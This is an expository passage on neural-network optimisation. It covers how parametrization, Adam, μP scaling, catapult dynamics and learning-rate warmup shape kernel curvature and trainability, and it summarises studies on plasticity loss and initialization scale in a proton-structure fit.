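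Writing every parameter $\theta$ as $\alpha\psi$ and training $\psi$ instead leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies its parameter Jacobian by $\alpha$, so $A_x$, $K$ and the gradient energy are all multiplied by $\alpha^2$. Dividing the step size by $\alpha^2$ restores the original training path exactly. For example, in a ReLU network of width 256 with He initialization, writing each weight as $\sqrt{2/256}$ times a standard Gaussian parameter reduces the gradient energy by a factor of 128 but has no effect on trainability. Whether a gradient is small therefore depends on the parametrization and the step size.

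Other changes of parameters do more than rescale the kernel. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026), in *The proton structure one mode at a time*, compare three ways of writing the line $f(x)=ax$:

| Slope | Kernel divided by $xx'$ | Value at $a=1$ | Value at $a=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=\theta$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a=\theta^3$ | $9\theta^4$ | 9 | 0.0009 |
| $a=\theta_1\theta_2$, equal factors | $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$ | 2 | 0.002 |

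All three can represent the same lines, but the second and third learn very slowly from a nearly flat line.

The optimizer matters too. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these estimates, then, ignoring momentum, a step on one example changes the outputs by about

$$-\eta\,JP^{-1}J^\top e,$$

so $JP^{-1}J^\top$ takes the place of the structure matrix. In the quadratic with curvatures 1 and 100, the gradient at $a=b=1$ is $(1,100)$. Dividing by it makes both curvatures 1, which removes the ill-conditioning completely. But if we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the two gradient entries become 71 and −70. Adam then rescales both directions almost equally, and the condition number stays near 100.

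Adam can also make the start of training less stable. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, measured the largest eigenvalue of Adam's preconditioned Hessian, $P^{-1}H$, in fully connected networks. It started at around $10^6$ with standard initialization, because some entries of the first gradient were close to zero and Adam divides by them. Their stability threshold at a step size of 0.001 is only about 38,000.

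### Choosing initial weights and step sizes together

Because the effects of the initial weights and the step size depend on each other, some scaling rules set both as a function of width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed the best known of these rules, the maximal-update parametrization (μP). It aims to make hidden activities change by the same amount per step at any network width.

Consider one hidden layer of $N$ units, with activities, input length and output error all of order 1. If the output weights have size $a$ and the input weights are trained with step size $\eta_{\text{in}}$, one step changes each activity by about $\eta_{\text{in}}a$. These changes all push the output in the same direction, so it moves by about $N\eta_{\text{in}}a^2$ in total.

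| | Lazy scaling | Larger input step only | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of initial output weights | $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/\sqrt N$ | $1/N$ |
| Step size for input weights | 1 | $\sqrt N$ | $N$ |
| Change in each activity | $1/\sqrt N$ | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting change in output | 1 | $\sqrt N$ | 1 |

In the lazy scaling, the activities hardly move when $N$ is large. Raising the step size alone makes them move but causes the output to explode. μP avoids both problems by also starting with smaller output weights. (The output weights use a step size of order $1/N$ in all three columns.)

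The same reasoning extends to depth in residual networks. With $L$ residual blocks, a branch multiplier of $1/\sqrt L$ keeps the signal stable at initialization, when the branches are random. Changes made by training can all point the same way, so their sum grows like $L$ instead of $\sqrt L$. Each one-layer branch can therefore change by only about $1/\sqrt L$ before the multiplier is applied. SGD stays within this limit automatically because backpropagation multiplies the branch's gradient by the same factor. Adam largely cancels that factor, so its step size must shrink like $1/\sqrt L$, a tenfold reduction for 100 blocks.

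### A loss spike that lowers the curvature

When the step size exceeds the limit set by the initial curvature, a fixed-kernel model diverges. A real network may recover. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain this with the model $f=u\cdot v/\sqrt N$, where $u$ and $v$ are parameter vectors of length $N$ and the target is 0. Its kernel is the single number $\lambda=(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2)/N$, and gradient descent follows

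$$f_{t+1}=\left(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{N}\right)f_t,\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{N}\,(\eta\lambda_t-4).$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is between 2 and 4, the output at first grows at every step. Once $f^2$ is comparable to $N$, the second equation sharply reduces $\lambda$, and training becomes stable again. Iterating the equations with $N=1{,}000$, $\eta=1.5$, $\lambda_0=2$ and $f_0=1$ gives:

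| Step | Loss | $\lambda$ | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.97 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 14 |

The loss then goes to zero. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. In this model it occurs for step sizes between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, and training diverges at larger step sizes. In their experiments with ReLU networks and squared error, the upper limit was about $12/\lambda_0$. The catapult effect may be another reason why the ten-layer networks of Xiao and colleagues could be trained with step sizes up to twice the predicted limit.

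### Learning-rate warmup

Warmup starts with a small step size and raises it, usually linearly, to a peak. In their 2024 experiments with image classifiers and small language models, Kalra and Barkeshli found that warmup helped mainly by allowing a higher peak. How much it helped depended on the initialization. Critical networks with standard scaling start with large outputs and high curvature, and warmup gives the curvature time to fall early in training, before the step size peaks. Networks with μP, and standard transformers with normalization, start in a flat region. Warmup widened their range of usable step sizes but did little to improve the best result.

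With Adam, when the peak learning rate was too high, the loss stayed near its starting value instead of growing without limit. Some layers or residual blocks often output only zeros, which blocked the gradient. Kalra and Barkeshli prevented many of these failures without warmup by starting Adam's running average of squared gradients at the first squared gradient instead of zero.

Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, propose a bound that ties curvature to the remaining loss:

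$$\|\nabla^2F(\theta)\|\le H_0+H_1\,(F(\theta)-F_*).$$

As the loss falls, the bound on the curvature falls and the safe step size rises, which produces a warmup schedule. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a bound in which the remaining loss is raised to a general power. For language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, Alimisis and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between curvature and loss early in training. However, they estimated curvature by comparing gradients from two different batches, so their estimate also contains sampling noise. In a 70-million-parameter model, the curvature fell during about the first 20% of the total reduction in loss, then rose again.

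Warmup can help even when the curvature never changes. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, analyze a fixed quadratic. If one direction has curvature $h$ and the peak step size gives $\eta h=1.9$, each step at the peak multiplies the error in that direction by −0.9, so the error shrinks slowly and flips sign every step. During warmup, $\eta h$ passes through 1, where a single step removes the error. On average, one warmup step reduces the error in this direction as much as ten steps at the peak.

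They also trained language models with up to 350 million parameters. Some configurations trained successfully only with warmup, and the minimum warmup needed was longer for higher peak learning rates, larger models and smaller batches. The best runs used far more warmup than this minimum, between 30,000 and 50,000 of their 128,000 steps.

Warmup and catapults can therefore make training possible when the largest eigenvalue at initialization is too high for the desired step size. Lowering that eigenvalue permits larger steps, which also speed up learning along the slow directions. Neither warmup nor catapults help much when the error lies along directions with eigenvalues close to zero and the gradients are too weak to change those eigenvalues. The deepest ordered networks of Matveev and colleagues, which never trained, are an example.

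### Losing fast directions over many tasks

Training can also leave a network with a worse spectrum than it started with. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks, starting each with the weights left by the previous one. Many networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) attribute this loss to the disappearance of useful curvature directions.

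They call an eigenvalue fast if its error component shrinks to a fraction $\gamma$ or less within the $T$ steps available for a task. With a fixed kernel, this requires approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\;\ge\;\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\eta T}.$$

With $\eta=0.01$, 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.001$, the threshold is 0.69. If too much of a new task's error lies along slower directions, the network can't learn the task in time.

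In one experiment, each task was to classify MNIST digits after applying one random shuffle of the pixels to every image. This preserves all inner products between images, and Prakash and colleagues prove that it leaves the infinite-width kernel unchanged. Later tasks are therefore no harder for a fresh network, so the deterioration must come from earlier training. In a linearized ReLU network of width 1,000, training accuracy and the number of fast eigenvalues fell together. In a convolutional network that learned to separate pairs of ImageNet classes, the Hessian had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50, but nearly all of them had shrunk towards zero by task 300.

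Their theorem supports this explanation less than they suggest. It guarantees only that a slow component keeps at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its size. With $\gamma=0.001$, as in their experiment, a task that requires a hundredfold reduction in error could start with all its error along slow directions and still satisfy the condition.

The proposed remedy combines weight decay with a reward for varied activities. It preserved the network's ability to learn in all four test environments, which included a simulated walking robot. The reward alone failed in all four, and weight decay alone failed on the ImageNet tasks. Weight decay also adds a constant to every Hessian eigenvalue, but this added curvature only pulls weights towards zero. A healthier Hessian spectrum therefore doesn't always mean the network can reduce a new task's error faster.

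### Smaller initial weights in a particle-physics fit

In October 2026, Chiefa and colleagues published a direct test of how the scale of the initial weights affects both the kernel and the success of training. Their network, which estimates how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, has two tanh layers with 25 and 20 units, eight outputs and 763 parameters. They fitted it to 2,968 synthetic data points with plain gradient descent for 20,000 epochs.

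Each layer's initial weight variance was the Xavier variance raised to a power $k$, so $k=1$ is the usual Xavier initialization and larger values of $k$ give smaller weights. Each setting had 120 runs. The table counts a kernel direction if its eigenvalue exceeds $10^{-12}$ times the largest eigenvalue.

| Exponent $k$ | Kernel directions at the start | Course of the training loss | Median epoch at which loss fell below 3 |
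|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 134 | smooth fall | early |
| 1 | 77 | smooth fall | early |
| 2 | 51 | intermediate | early |
| 3 | 33 | plateau, then sudden drop | 2,500 |
| 4 | 25 | plateau, then sudden drop | 5,400 |
| 5 | 15 | plateau, then sudden drop in most runs | at least 10,000 |

At $k=5$, 22 of the 120 runs never left the plateau, and 31% never reached a loss of 2.3, which is slightly above the final loss of successful runs.

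The plateau occurs because tanh is almost exactly linear when the weights are very small, so each output can only combine a constant and the network's two inputs, a momentum fraction $x$ and its logarithm. That allows at most 24 independent directions for eight outputs, and fixed factors that multiply the outputs reduce the measured number to 15. The network can fit the data only after its weights have grown enough to make tanh nonlinear. The eigenvalues then rise by several orders of magnitude as the loss drops.

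Freezing the kernel confirmed this. The initial kernel predicted the loss well throughout training for $k\le1$, but only until the network left its initial linear regime for $k\ge2$. With the final kernel from $k=3$ or $k=5$, the equations reached the correct solution within 500 epochs, when the real network was still on its plateau.

The best results came from weights slightly larger than usual, at $k$ of about 0.6. When $k<1$, the largest eigenvalue started above the stability limit but fell to it during training, as at the edge of stability. All the runs in the table used the same step size, although the smaller kernels at large $k$ would have allowed a larger one. Some of the failed runs might therefore have succeeded with a step size suited to their kernel.
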